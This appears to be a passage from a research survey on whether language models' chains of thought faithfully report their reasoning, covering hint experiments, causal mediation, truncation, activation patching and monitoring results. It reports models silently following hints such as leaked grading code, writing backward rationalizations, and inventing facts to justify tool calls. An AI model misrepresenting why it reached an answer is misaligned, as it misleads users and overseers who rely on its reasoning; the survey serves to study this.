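Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, call the experiment the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind, but agree that the models may have retrieved a stored fact about themselves. They add that an outsider could also estimate how much a model weighs each factor by sampling enough of its choices, as the experimenters did.

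A later replication gives some evidence against bypassing. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained five sizes of the openly available model Qwen3 on choices by 100 characters. All five learned to choose well, but only the largest began to report its new preferences accurately. In a further run of the largest model, its choices matched the intended weights at 0.82 after 1,000 training steps, but its reports matched its choices at only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although the model was never trained to report anything. Preferences can thus guide a model's choices before the model can describe them. The delay did not appear in two Gemma 4 models, though again only the larger one reported accurately.

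The researchers then looked for the source of the reports by taking the model from both stages and training a small add-on for each, which held the preferences of one new character. They made 32 such pairs and estimated how much each part of an add-on contributed to choosing and to reporting. The similarity between these two patterns of contributions averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones, on a scale where 1 means identical. The researchers also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the other. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the add-on's effect.

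This suggests that the accurate models drew on some of the same stored preferences for both tasks, as expected if they hadn't learned to give the reports separately. But the two groups' scores overlapped, so the test can't show whether a particular model's report depends on its preferences. Atkinson and colleagues note that an accurate model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", whose reports match its preferences without drawing on them.

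These experiments all compare reports with average weights. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, came closer to testing the reason for a single choice. They had models from four families, including GPT-5-mini, choose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software with four attributes each, and name the attribute that mattered most. The models had no special training for the task. In 61% of cases, they named the attribute that mattered most according to the fitted weights. Disagreements were most common when two attributes had contributed almost equally.

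For 314 choices where the model's report and the fitted weights disagreed about which attribute mattered most, the researchers removed each attribute in turn. Removing the one identified from the fitted weights changed the model's choice in 59% of cases, and removing the one the model had named changed it in 36%. Some of these changes were probably noise, since across the main experiment the models made the same choice only 73% of the time when a problem was repeated or its options and attributes were reordered. Still, many of the mistaken reports may have named an attribute that influenced the choice but wasn't the most important.

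## Hints that models follow without mentioning them

The hotel experiment showed that position affected a model's recommendations on average, but not which recommendations it changed. Researchers use hint experiments to try to identify the individual answers that a hint changed. They ask a model a question, ask it again with a hint towards a wrong answer, and keep the cases where the model switches to that answer. They then check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint.

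Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). As Barez and colleagues describe it, they reordered the options of multiple-choice questions in the prompt so that the correct answer was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often answered B when B was wrong, and accuracy fell by up to 36% on a set of tasks. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and supported whichever answer the model had given.

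Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested six kinds of hint on reasoning models, which developers train to write out a long chain of thought before answering. The hints included an opinion about the answer, an answer hidden in the question's metadata and what looked like leaked grading code. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

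*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models with openly available weights. Young asked each model 498 questions, first without a hint and then with each kind of hint. For a given question, every hint pointed to the same randomly chosen wrong option. With the five kinds of hint that added text to the prompt, models switched to the hinted option 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size did little to predict its rate.

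Anthropic had meanwhile stopped relying on such tests, stating that its recent models no longer followed hints often enough for the results to mean much. In 2026, Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, checked this with thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. All of them still followed some wrong hints. The newer Claude models followed them less often than those in Chen and colleagues' study, though Fable 5 followed them more often than any other Claude model that Redwood ran. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints especially often and rarely mentioned them. The developers of the newest closed models release only a summary of the reasoning, so a model may have mentioned a hint that was left out of the summary.

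### What a switch establishes

A switch suggests that the hint was a but-for cause of the answer, but models can give different answers to the same question. Suppose a model picks option B in 20% of runs without a hint and 40% with one. Researchers who ask once without the hint and once with it will see a switch to B in 32% of pairs (0.8 × 0.4). If the hint had no effect, they would still see a switch in 16% of pairs (0.8 × 0.2). So up to half of the switches may not be caused by the hint, and in those cases the model is right not to mention it.

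Chen and colleagues use a formula to correct for answers that change by chance, and Young uses the setting at which models' answers vary least. *CRoS* (2026) instead uses open-ended questions that the model first answers correctly, since a model is unlikely to give one particular wrong answer by chance.

Keeping only the cases where the model switched answers also discards those where a hint made an answer more likely without causing a switch. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) measured these smaller effects in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*. They asked three small models the same multiple-choice questions hundreds of times, with and without a line such as "My dog thinks the answer is (B)", and compared the log-odds of the suggested answer, ln(p / (1 − p)) for a probability p. On average, a given hint raised the log-odds by about the same amount for any starting probability between 10%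 and 90%.

A hint that adds 1 to the log-odds of the suggested answer raises its probability from 20% to about 40%, from 50% to 73%, or from 80% to 92%. The hint is equally strong in each case by this measure, but a model that starts at 80% would usually have given the suggested answer anyway, so a study that counts switched answers will mostly miss the effect. Such hints are partial influences that are sometimes but-for causes.

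The models gave more weight to a professor's suggestion than to a friend's, but about the same weight to a friend's and a dog's. Two of them moved towards the suggested answer even when the prompt described its source as never right, or as right only 25% of the time, which is no better than guessing among four options. One model wrote "I must trust the Dog's intuition." If the hint did change that model's answer, its explanation was accurate, even though the reason was poor.

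### What counts as a mention

The measured rate of acknowledgement also depends on the method used to decide whether a chain of thought acknowledges the hint. Young's companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 switches. A search for telltale phrases found acknowledgement in 74.4% of them. Adding a panel of three language models to judge the cases that the search had missed raised this to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint, put it at 69.7%. The table compares the last two methods by type of hint.

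| Hint | Search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| An expert's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| An answer in the question's metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The answer the grading system expects | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| An answer obtained by unauthorized access | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The gap for experts comes largely from responses in which a model notes that the professor suggested B, then adds, "After careful analysis of the chemical properties, I also arrive at B." The phrase search counts this as acknowledgement, but Claude Sonnet 4 does not, because the text treats the professor's view as incidental. If the hint did change the answer, the model has named the hint but misdescribed its effect, which counting mentions can't detect. The model's statement may be complete, but it is unfaithful because it presents the conclusion as independent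 when the model would not have reached it alone.

Redwood Research had the same difficulty when it failed to reproduce Chen and colleagues' figures for DeepSeek-R1. Using an older judge, Claude 3 Opus, it measured much less acknowledgement than with Claude Opus 4.8 on the same texts, and came close to the published rate. Comparisons between studies are therefore unreliable, and even those within one study can depend on the judge. Qwen3.5-27B, for example, ranked first of Young's 12 models under the search and panel but seventh under Claude Sonnet 4.

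The measured rate of acknowledgement also depends on which text the judge reads. With a rough keyword search, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement, but final answers usually leave out most of the reasoning. A better test would compare how often models omit hints with how often they omit other considerations that mattered equally. Either way, people who read only the answer will seldom learn about the hint.

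### Silence as incompleteness

Most of these studies count a chain of thought as unfaithful if the model follows a hint without mentioning it. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava object that leaving out the hint shows only that the account is incomplete. Language models carry out many computations in parallel, and a few paragraphs can describe only some of them. A chain of thought may omit the hint and still correctly describe other steps that led to the answer. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) also describes omitting a hint as incompleteness, but counts incompleteness as a type of unfaithfulness.

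A model that doesn't mention a hint may also give reasoning that is false throughout. Barez and colleagues describe a Claude model that was given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. It wrote out a derivation in which a cosine came to 0.8 and 0.8 led to 4. When researchers traced the model's internal activity, they found that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing 0.8 because that would produce 4. The derivation left out the hint and reversed the order in which the model had arrived at the numbers.

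So if a text omits the hint, the rest of it may or may not be faithful. Zaman and Srivastava looked for further evidence in several ways, such as altering the reasoning or the model's knowledge of it to see whether the answer changed. They mainly tested three small models, from the Llama and Gemma families, with three hints: a Stanford professor's opinion, an answer in the metadata, and black squares that marked the correct option in worked examples and the suggested option in the question. When the models followed a hint, they failed to mention it in about 80% or more of cases, and they almost never mentioned the metadata or the squares.

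### Sampling until a mention appears

If a hint shapes the reasoning every time but the text reports it only sometimes, asking again should eventually produce a mention. Zaman and Srivastava generated 128 responses to each question and kept those that gave the hinted answer. If n responses remain and c of them mention the hint, the chance that a random selection of k includes at least one mention is

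1 − (number of ways to choose k responses from the n − c silent ones) / (number of ways to choose k from all n).

With the professor's hint, this chance rose to nearly 90% for the Gemma model at k = 16. It rose more slowly for the two Llama models and stayed below 50%. It hardly rose with the metadata or the squares. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of what looks like unfaithfulness under the professor's hint is incompleteness.

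The chance that a model mentions the hint at least once rises with more samples, even if each mention is random. If a model mentions the hint in 10% of responses, independently each time, 16 responses will include at least one mention 81% of the time (1 − 0.9^16). The increase therefore doesn't show whether the responses that omit the hint are faithful but incomplete or are rationalizations.

Zaman and Srivastava reply that if mentions were random, they would grow similarly for every type of hint as more responses are sampled, differing only in the base rate, whereas they found steep growth for one type and almost none for the others. But a difference in base rates is enough to produce that pattern. At a base rate of 0.1%, the chance that any of 16 responses mentions the hint is less than 2%, so the curve would look flat. They also blame tight limits on the length of the reasoning, but drawing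 more samples doesn't make any of them longer. Someone who asks a question once still gets only one chain of thought, which can leave out the hint even if another would have mentioned it.

The automatic judge that looked for mentions was also unreliable. Zaman and Srivastava checked it against their own reading of 100 responses and found that only 36% of the responses it flagged acknowledged the hint's influence (its precision), and that it flagged only 31% of the responses that did (its recall). Together with its overall accuracy of 80%, these figures imply that 16 responses contained an acknowledgement, of which the judge found 5, and that it raised 9 false alarms among the other 84. At that rate, the judge would flag at least one response in a set of 16 with no acknowledgements about 84% of the time. It cannot have raised false alarms this often with the metadata and the squares, or those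 curves would have risen too, but it may have done so with the professor.

They reply that false alarms matter little because they mostly study the responses the judge marked as silent. To account for mentions the judge missed, they repeated the tests that alter the reasoning or the model, using only responses with no words related to the hint, and the results barely changed. This is a good answer for those tests, but not for repeated sampling, which counts the responses the judge marked as mentions. A judge based on GPT-4o did much better on the same 100 responses, with 80% precision, so rerunning the sampling with that judge would remove much of the doubt.

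### Two routes from a hint to an answer

A hint can act on the answer directly, or by changing the reasoning that the model writes on the way. To separate these routes, let p(x, c) be the probability of the hinted answer when the model sees prompt x followed by reasoning c. Let x_h be the same prompt with the hint added, and c_h the reasoning that the model writes after seeing it. Zaman and Srivastava use two standard quantities, averaged over many questions:

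Natural direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

Natural indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c).

Researchers measure the direct effect of a hint by adding the hint but keeping the reasoning that the model wrote without it. They measure the indirect effect by leaving the hint out but supplying the reasoning that the model wrote with it. Nobody can observe these combinations in a person, but researchers can create them in a model by pasting reasoning from one run into another, then read off the probability of the model's answer.

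The table gives invented probabilities of the hinted answer in the four conditions.

| | Reasoning written without the hint | Reasoning written with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without the hint | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Prompt with the hint | 0.35 | 0.80 |

The direct effect is 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.15, and the indirect effect is 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30. The total effect is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, which is 0.15 more than their sum. This difference is the interaction, the part of the effect that appears only when the hint and the hinted reasoning are both present. For instance, a weak argument for B might raise the model's chance of choosing B by more when a professor has also recommended B.

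How much of the effect passed through the reasoning therefore depends on how one handles the interaction. Imai and colleagues' formula for the indirect effect keeps the treatment in place, here by leaving the hint in the prompt. It gives 0.80 − 0.35 = 0.45, or three-quarters of the total, whereas Zaman and Srivastava's gives half. Both formulas are valid, so a claim that reasoning "mediates half the effect" is hard to interpret unless the formula is specified.

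In the experiments, the balance between direct and indirect effects varied with the type of hint. With the professor's opinion, both usually mattered, and which was larger depended on the model and the questions. With the metadata, which gives the answer away, the direct effect generally dominated. With the black squares, the indirect effect was generally larger, perhaps because the model had no explicit statement to copy. A larger model, Qwen3 32B, showed a negative indirect effect with the metadata, meaning that the reasoning it wrote after seeing the hint made the hinted answer less likely.

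Models given a hint sometimes made reasoning errors that seemed to come from it. One model reinterpreted an "electrical path" as a physical path that had to be kept clear, which suited the hinted answer. Its reasoning never mentioned the hint, but the hint had apparently changed how it read the question.

These results are good evidence that reasoning can carry a hint's influence without mentioning the hint. Zaman and Srivastava add that the reasoning is therefore not purely post hoc, which follows if "post hoc" means having no effect on the answer. But a model could settle on the hinted answer as soon as it reads the hint, write a rationalization for it, and then rely on that text when it answers. The rationalization would be causally relevant and still unfaithful, like the false test report that led a model to recommend releasing software.

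The indirect effect could also arise simply because models often state their answer within the reasoning, as Zaman and Srivastava observe. If the transplanted text ends with "so the answer must be B", the model will probably answer B whatever led to that line. Researchers would then measure a large indirect effect even if the earlier text contributed nothing to the answer. They can rule this out by cutting the text off before the answer.

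### Cutting the reasoning short

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) asked a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions 100 times each, with and without a professor's hint towards a wrong answer. On 40 questions, the hint raised the share of hinted answers by more than 10 percentage points. For each of these, they picked by hand a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, then cut it off after each sentence in turn.

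They then removed the hint, placed the first sentence of this reasoning after the question, and let the model continue 100 times. They did the same with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end. The share of continuations that gave the hinted answer usually climbed gradually and seldom jumped at any one sentence. Because the rise began well before the end, a concluding line that states the answer can't explain it. The reasoning was also plausible enough that the model didn't immediately reject it without the hint.

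A model makes many small decisions as it writes, such as which fact to recall and whether to go back and check a step, and the hint biases many of them slightly. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". On this account, the hint's influence is spread over the whole text, so it could not be captured by inserting one missing line into the argument.

The rising curves are weaker evidence for this than they look, because the researchers chose texts that ended in the hinted answer. Suppose a model that has never seen a hint answers B in 20% of runs. If we take one of those runs, cut it off after each sentence in turn and let the model continue from there, the share of B answers will rise from about 20% to nearly 100%, even though the model saw no hint. Comparing the curves with those from unhinted reasoning that happened to reach the same wrong answer would show how much of the rise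 is due to the hint.

Another result does not depend on this selection, because it covers all the reasoning they collected. The word "Wait", which models often write before reconsidering a step, appeared 30% less often when the prompt included a hint. This suggests that the hint made the model less likely to reconsider its work. The effect would be hard to notice from a single text, since a reader cannot see where the model would otherwise have reconsidered.

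### Whether the reasoning explains the answer

Barez and colleagues draw the harsher conclusion from the same kind of evidence that a chain of thought alone does not explain the model's answer. Their definition of "faithful" requires completeness, so a chain of thought that omits a decisive hint is unfaithful by definition. Their dispute with Zaman and Srivastava is therefore partly about what "faithful" means.

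The papers by Zaman and Srivastava and by Barez and colleagues agree on more than their titles suggest. Both start from the fact that models compute in parallel while text is sequential. Barez and colleagues add that a model may have several routes to the same answer. Asked for the square root of 144, it might retrieve the fact that 12 × 12 is 144, carry out a calculation and match the question to similar ones from its training, all at once. A text that reports one of these routes could be faithful, but readers would be wrong to think that the answer depended on that route. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that it is unreasonable to expect a complete account, while Barez and colleagues conclude that it is unsafe to rely on the account one gets. Both can be right, because the information is still missing even if the omission is excusable.

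Barez and colleagues answer Zaman and Srivastava in one sentence of the latest version of their paper. They grant that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but hold that any notable amount is still a dangerous risk. This doesn't address the argument about incompleteness, but it explains why they think that argument matters less than how people use chains of thought. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought, and found that 21.7% relied on the reasoning as an account of the model's computation, either in their methods or in arguments for safety. Among papers on medical AI, 14 of 35 did so.

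People fail this standard too, as the stocking shoppers did, but Barez and colleagues argue that in critical settings others can check a person's account against documents, while users often accept a model's reasoning without such a check. Researchers may also inspect a model's internal activity in ways that would be unacceptable with a person. Barez and colleagues consider chains of thought useful for communication and monitoring, but they want anyone who presents one as an explanation to test it first.

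### When an omission misleads

Whether omitting a hint misleads a reader depends partly on what the reader wants to learn. Someone monitoring a model may only need to know that it used improper information, and the reasoning can show this even if the model never says so. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* gives an invented example in which the hint is "7 + 8 * 2". The model writes that it dreamed it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. The dream is a false account of where the numbers came from, but no reader would think that the model had solved the original problem.

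METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, gave three models mathematics problems that they had failed in all ten attempts, together with clues to the answers. Because the answers were whole numbers rather than multiple-choice options, a model that got one right had almost certainly used the clue. Some clues stated the answer, and others took several steps to work out. In 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not decipher without written reasoning, METR found only three where the reasoning plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue.

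A separate model, OpenAI's o3, then read the problem and the reasoning without seeing the clue. It detected 99.3% of the runs that had used a clue and correctly identified 96.2% of those that had not. It did almost as well on the simplest clues, which the models often failed to acknowledge. However, the task may have made detection easier. The models had clues to problems they could not solve on their own, so a failed attempt followed by a sudden correct answer would reveal that they had used one. A professor's hint on a question with four plausible options need not leave such a trace, especially if it works by the small nudges that Macar and colleagues describe.

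If a model copies the answer to a geometry problem from a hint and then writes a valid proof without mentioning the hint, a reader can still check the proof to confirm that the answer is right. But the proof would badly mislead an examiner who wants to know whether the model can solve such problems.

The omission is most misleading when a reader treats the model's answer as independent of the hint. Suppose a doctor tells a model which diagnosis they suspect, and the model argues carefully for that diagnosis without mentioning the doctor's view. The doctor may take this as a second opinion. But with the invented probabilities above, the model would give that diagnosis 80% of the time after the doctor suggested it and 20% of the time otherwise, so its agreement is weak evidence that the doctor is right. Even if every medical consideration in the argument influenced the model, the doctor would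 still need to know that the suggestion did too.

Redwood Research found that all thirty models were less likely to acknowledge correct hints than wrong ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap arose because a model sometimes solves a problem on a second attempt without needing the hint. After Redwood removed questions that a model ever got right without a hint, the median gap was still 19 points. A doctor who shares their suspicions with a model, and is usually right, would therefore see it agree but seldom see it credit the suggestion. The doctor might then come to trust the model's diagnoses in cases where they have no suspicion to offer.

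## Editing the reasoning a model has written

Researchers can test whether an answer depends on the written steps by changing the steps and keeping the question the same. Hint experiments instead change the question and check what the reasoning mentions. Most tests that edit the steps go back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which tried several of them on a model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

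In the truncation test, the researchers cut off each chain of thought after each sentence in turn and asked the model to answer immediately. On algebra word problems, the model's answers with full reasoning and with no reasoning differed more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, they differed less than 10% of the time. The model hardly needed to reason about the science, scoring 96% on the easiest set with or without reasoning. On the algebra problems, reasoning raised its score from 28% to 43%.

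In the corruption test, the researchers planted a mistake in one sentence and let the model continue from there. In one problem, 30% of a people called Huhulians own a television, 24% of those own at least four, and the model had to find the share of all Huhulians who own at least four. The model had correctly reached 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, it went on to calculate 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

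Lanham and colleagues also tested whether reasoning helps a model for reasons other than its content. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy over having no reasoning, so extra time to compute does not seem to explain the benefit. Paraphrasing the reasoning barely changed accuracy, which is evidence against a hidden code in the wording. On seven of eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the larger model did.

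Truncation can change the probability of an answer without changing the answer itself, so some later work measures probabilities. *LIFT* (2025) calculates how far the log-probability of the answer falls when researchers remove a step and everything after it. If the answer has a probability of 96% with the full reasoning and 60% without the last three steps, the model will usually still give that answer, but the log-probability falls by ln(0.96 / 0.60), or about 0.47.

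### One lookup, two kinds of edit

If deleting or garbling a step changes a model's answer, the answer may have depended on that step, or the damaged text may have disrupted the model's reasoning. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, designed edits that should each produce one particular new answer. They gave models lists of facts about made-up names, which the models could not have learned in training, and asked questions that required two to six lookups.

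In an invented item of the same kind, a list gives the guide of Dax as Morv, the rival of Morv as Plim, and the rival of Tobe as Sark. The model must name the rival of the guide of Dax. It writes "Step 1: Morv", then "Step 2: Plim", and answers Plim.

A researcher changes "Morv" to "Tobe" in step 1, deletes everything after it, and lets the model continue. If the model relies on the step, it will look up the rival of Tobe and answer Sark.

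The other method, activation patching, changes the model's internal representation of the text but not the text itself. A model represents each piece of text as numbers called activations, which it updates layer by layer and uses to write later text. The researcher runs a second prompt in which the guide of Dax is Tobe, so that the model writes "Step 1: Tobe", and records the activations for that name at one layer. The researcher then runs the original prompt and, at the same layer, replaces the activations for "Morv" with the recorded ones. The written name is still "Morv", but from that layer onwards the model uses the activations for "Tobe".

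| Answer after either edit | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Sark | The model used the new content of step 1 |
| Plim | The model did not need step 1, or it recovered the original name |
| Anything else | The edit confused the model, or the model used the new name and then made a mistake |

In the real experiment, patching activations at layer 8 of 36 in Qwen3-4B, a small open model, changed its answer to the predicted value in 76.9% of cases. Editing the text did so in 88.2% of cases.

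The control tests make it hard to dismiss these figures as side effects. When the researchers inserted the same activations at a random point outside the step, the model gave the predicted answer only 11.3% of the time. Inserting them after the model had answered never changed the answer. When they inserted activations for a name that came from a different item and was not in the current list, the model answered with that name only 1% to 15% of the time, so it was not simply repeating whatever name they inserted. When they patched the relevant fact in the original list and had the model write all its reasoning again, it gave the predicted answer 83% of the time, which they treat as the most that patching could achieve.

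Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much the answer depends on the stated steps, by 11.4 percentage points on the same items. They explain that a model may simply reread the edited text. But if the question is whether the answer depends on the written steps, rereading them should count as dependence. Patching also changes less than text editing does, because the layers below the patch still process the original name. Even patching the list itself reached only 83%, less than text editing did, so part of the gap probably reflects the limits of patching.

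The effect of patching also depends on the layer. Patching the earliest layers has almost the same effect as swapping the word, but by layer 20 patching has no effect, apparently because the model has already passed the information on.

A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, gave the predicted answer after patching in 68.4% of cases with two lookups but only 29.7% with six. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane interpret this as the written steps becoming mere narration as the task gets harder. However, some of the fall may be due to mistakes in later steps. The model's score for text edits was only 9 to 19 points higher across this range, so it must also have dropped below 50% at six lookups. With six lookups, a model that adopts the new name in step 1 still has to get five more lookups right to reach the predicted answer. If it got each one right 85% of the time, it would succeed in only 44% of cases (0.85^5),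 even if it always relied on the edited step.

Both models are small and belong to the same family, and only 120 of the smaller one's 250 original runs were correct and in the right format. The task is also unusually suitable for the method. The prompt required the models to write down every intermediate name, and each name had a definite alternative with a definite consequence. A step such as "the patient's history makes this less likely" has no single alternative, so it would be much harder to predict what should follow from changing it.

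### Why a predicted answer is better evidence

Suppose a researcher garbles step 1 and the model answers "Gorp". The step made a difference in some sense, but almost any damage to the model would have made one too. Davidson's climber illustrates the same problem. His wish to be rid of the man on his rope unnerves him and makes his hands slip, but they might have slipped in the same way if some equally horrible thought had crossed his mind.

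We could test this, in principle, by changing what the climber wants. A climber who lets go on purpose would act differently if he had decided to drop his rucksack instead, but one whose hands slip from horror would drop the same man whatever the horrible thought was about. The lookup experiment is similar. When the step changes from Morv to Tobe, the answer changes from Plim to Sark, as it should if the model uses the name in the step to find the next one. A confused model would be unlikely to choose Sark so often.

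In 1963, Davidson hoped that someone would state sufficient conditions for acting intentionally, but by 1973, in "Freedom to Act", he had concluded that no one could, at least without relying on the idea of intention itself. The lookup experiment avoids this difficulty because the researchers need to describe only one route, for one simple kind of step. Even so, a model could pass the test by a route they did not intend. If the list contained only one fact about Tobe, a model that picked whichever name appeared beside "Tobe" would answer Sark without using the information about who was whose rival.

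Measuring only disruption can give a very different result for the same model. In *Bypassing the Rationale*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) replaced the activations for a model's reasoning with ones from a run without reasoning. They measured how much less probable the reference answer became, and compared this with the effect of the same change at random positions. Qwen3-4B, the model that followed 76.9% of the patches in the lookup task, averaged zero on this measure for a set of yes-or-no questions such as whether Aristotle used a laptop.

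One likely reason is that the model can answer that question without looking anything up, but has to look up who guides Dax. The scoring method may also have contributed, because it sets very small effects to zero. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues add that a model may read its reasoning in an early layer and copy the information elsewhere, so that patching the reasoning in a later layer has no effect. They therefore warn that a score near zero does not always mean that the model bypassed its reasoning.

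### Answers that settle early

Even when a model needs its reasoning, it may not need all of it. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut off the reasoning of three models after each sentence and made them answer immediately. The study kept only problems that a model got wrong without reasoning. The model's confidence typically jumped at a single sentence, and in one model this jump was about 4.6 times as large as the next largest. The answer rarely changed after that. Depending on the set of problems, the jump came 13% to 23% of the way through the reasoning for Google's Gemma 4 model and 43% to 68% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

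This is compatible with the gradual rise that Macar, Bogdan and colleagues found when they cut off reasoning influenced by a hint. They let the model continue reasoning after each cut, so they measured which answer it was likely to reach eventually. A model could be likely to reach B well before it can answer B without further reasoning.

Scalena and colleagues then altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics problems. The model kept its answer 61% of the time when they changed 20% of the numbers up to and including the sentence where confidence jumped, and 95% of the time when they changed 20% of the numbers after that sentence. This somewhat exaggerates the difference, because in the first case they also removed the later text, which might have helped the model recover, while in the second they left all the earlier reasoning intact.

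They call the later steps epiphenomenal, meaning that these steps have no effect on the answer. That seems too strong, since changing half of the later numbers altered 28% of the answers. Many of the later sentences also recheck the result, and they may work like a proofreader, who leaves a correct text unchanged but would have fixed a mistake if there had been one. To find out, researchers would have to plant an error before the check and see whether the model catches it.

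Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, planted errors, though often ones that a model would not have written itself. They changed one step in a correct chain of thought, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. Gemma-2-9B then reached a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics problems, 22.3% on a broad set of exam questions and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. Its normal accuracy on these sets was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%, so it was more easily misled where it was less competent. The kind of error does not explain this pattern, because changed numbers led to wrong answers in 3.9% of cases on the school problems but 64.5% on harder multi-step arithmetic.

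This seems to contradict the lookup experiment, where the smaller model appeared to depend less on its steps as the task became harder. A difference in scoring helps to explain this. Jia and Mu counted any wrong answer after an edit, while Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane counted only one particular answer. A struggling model that adopts an error and then makes another mistake therefore counts as dependent on its reasoning under the first method but not under the second.

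Jia and Mu's method can also count a model as following the error when it went wrong for some other reason. They found that the wrong continuations reused more words from the planted errors than the other continuations did, which suggests that the model had often adopted the error. But human raters who read a random sample put the rate of following the error on the hardest set at 24%, compared with 44% from the automatic labels. The raters' figures kept the three sets in the same order, with 15% on the exam questions and 0% on the school mathematics.

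### Decisions before any reasoning

Some decisions may need no written reasoning at all. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to predict whether a model would call a tool, such as a search function, or reply without one. The classifier used only the model's activations just before it began to reason. Given one case where the model went on to call a tool and one where it did not, the classifier scored the first higher more than 90% of the time. This held for both main models, one of which was again Qwen3-4B, on both sets of tasks.

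The classifier may instead have detected a reason for the decision, such as the availability of a suitable tool, before the model had decided. Many of the tasks differed in whether such a tool was available, and a person could often predict the model's choice by reading the prompt. The early prediction also matched the one from the end of the reasoning only a little over 80% of the time, so the reasoning may have changed some decisions.

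To test whether these activations affected the decision, the researchers calculated how they differed on average between cases with and without a tool call, then added that difference to the model's activations or subtracted it. At the strongest setting, this reversed 11% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the tasks and the direction of the change. A similar adjustment based on an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none. This is good evidence that the activations affected the decision, but not that the decision was already final, because the researchers kept applying the adjustment while the model was reasoning and it could have worked by changing what the model wrote.

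The reasoning that followed was often a rationalization. When a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark" and the only available tool set the volume, the model normally explained that it could not play music. After the researchers pushed it towards calling a tool, it wrote that the tool only adjusted the volume, but then reasoned that "the correct action is to set the volume to 100", and did so. In one set of tasks, two AI judges agreed on how to classify 58 cases where Qwen3-4B had switched to calling a tool. They judged that in 53 of them it had invented facts, settings or user wishes to support the call.

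These findings make sense if a model relies on a written step mainly when the step contains information the model needs and cannot easily get another way. When Qwen3-4B looks up made-up names, each step supplies the name it needs for the next. It may need only the prompt to decide whether a tool suits a request. A model working on a hard mathematics problem needs its intermediate results until it has the answer, and then has little use for further steps. A larger model can do more of the work without writing it down, which would explain why Lanham and colleagues found that it relied less on its reasoning. This also means that there is no general answer to whether a model uses its reasoning, even for a single model.

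### When the answer stays the same

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* includes a simple version of these tests, which replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots. The test counts the original reasoning as faithful if the answer changes and as unfaithful if it doesn't, but neither conclusion follows from the result.

An unchanged answer may mean that the model has a backup way of reaching it. Earlier research on the internal parts of models had found such backups. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, disabled one layer at a time in a language model that was completing factual statements, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. When they disabled certain middle layers, later layers compensated for about 70% of the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation for smaller components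 in several families of models, though it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from text to text.

McGrath and colleagues give a simple model of how this can mislead an investigator. One part of a system supplies a value u. A second part supplies 0 while the first is working and u if the first fails. Disabling the first part therefore leaves the output at u, even though that part had been supplying all of it. This differs from overdetermination because the second part contributes nothing until the first fails.

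Written reasoning can have backups too. If someone deletes "Step 1: Morv", the model can find the guide of Dax in the list again and give the same answer, even though it may well have relied on the step when it was there. Replacing the name instead of deleting it helps, because it leaves no gap to fill, but the model may still notice that the step contradicts the list. In some of Jia and Mu's cases, the model wrote something like "wait, the problem says 3, not 7" and recovered. The planted error clearly affected what the model wrote next, but a test of only the final answer would find no effect.

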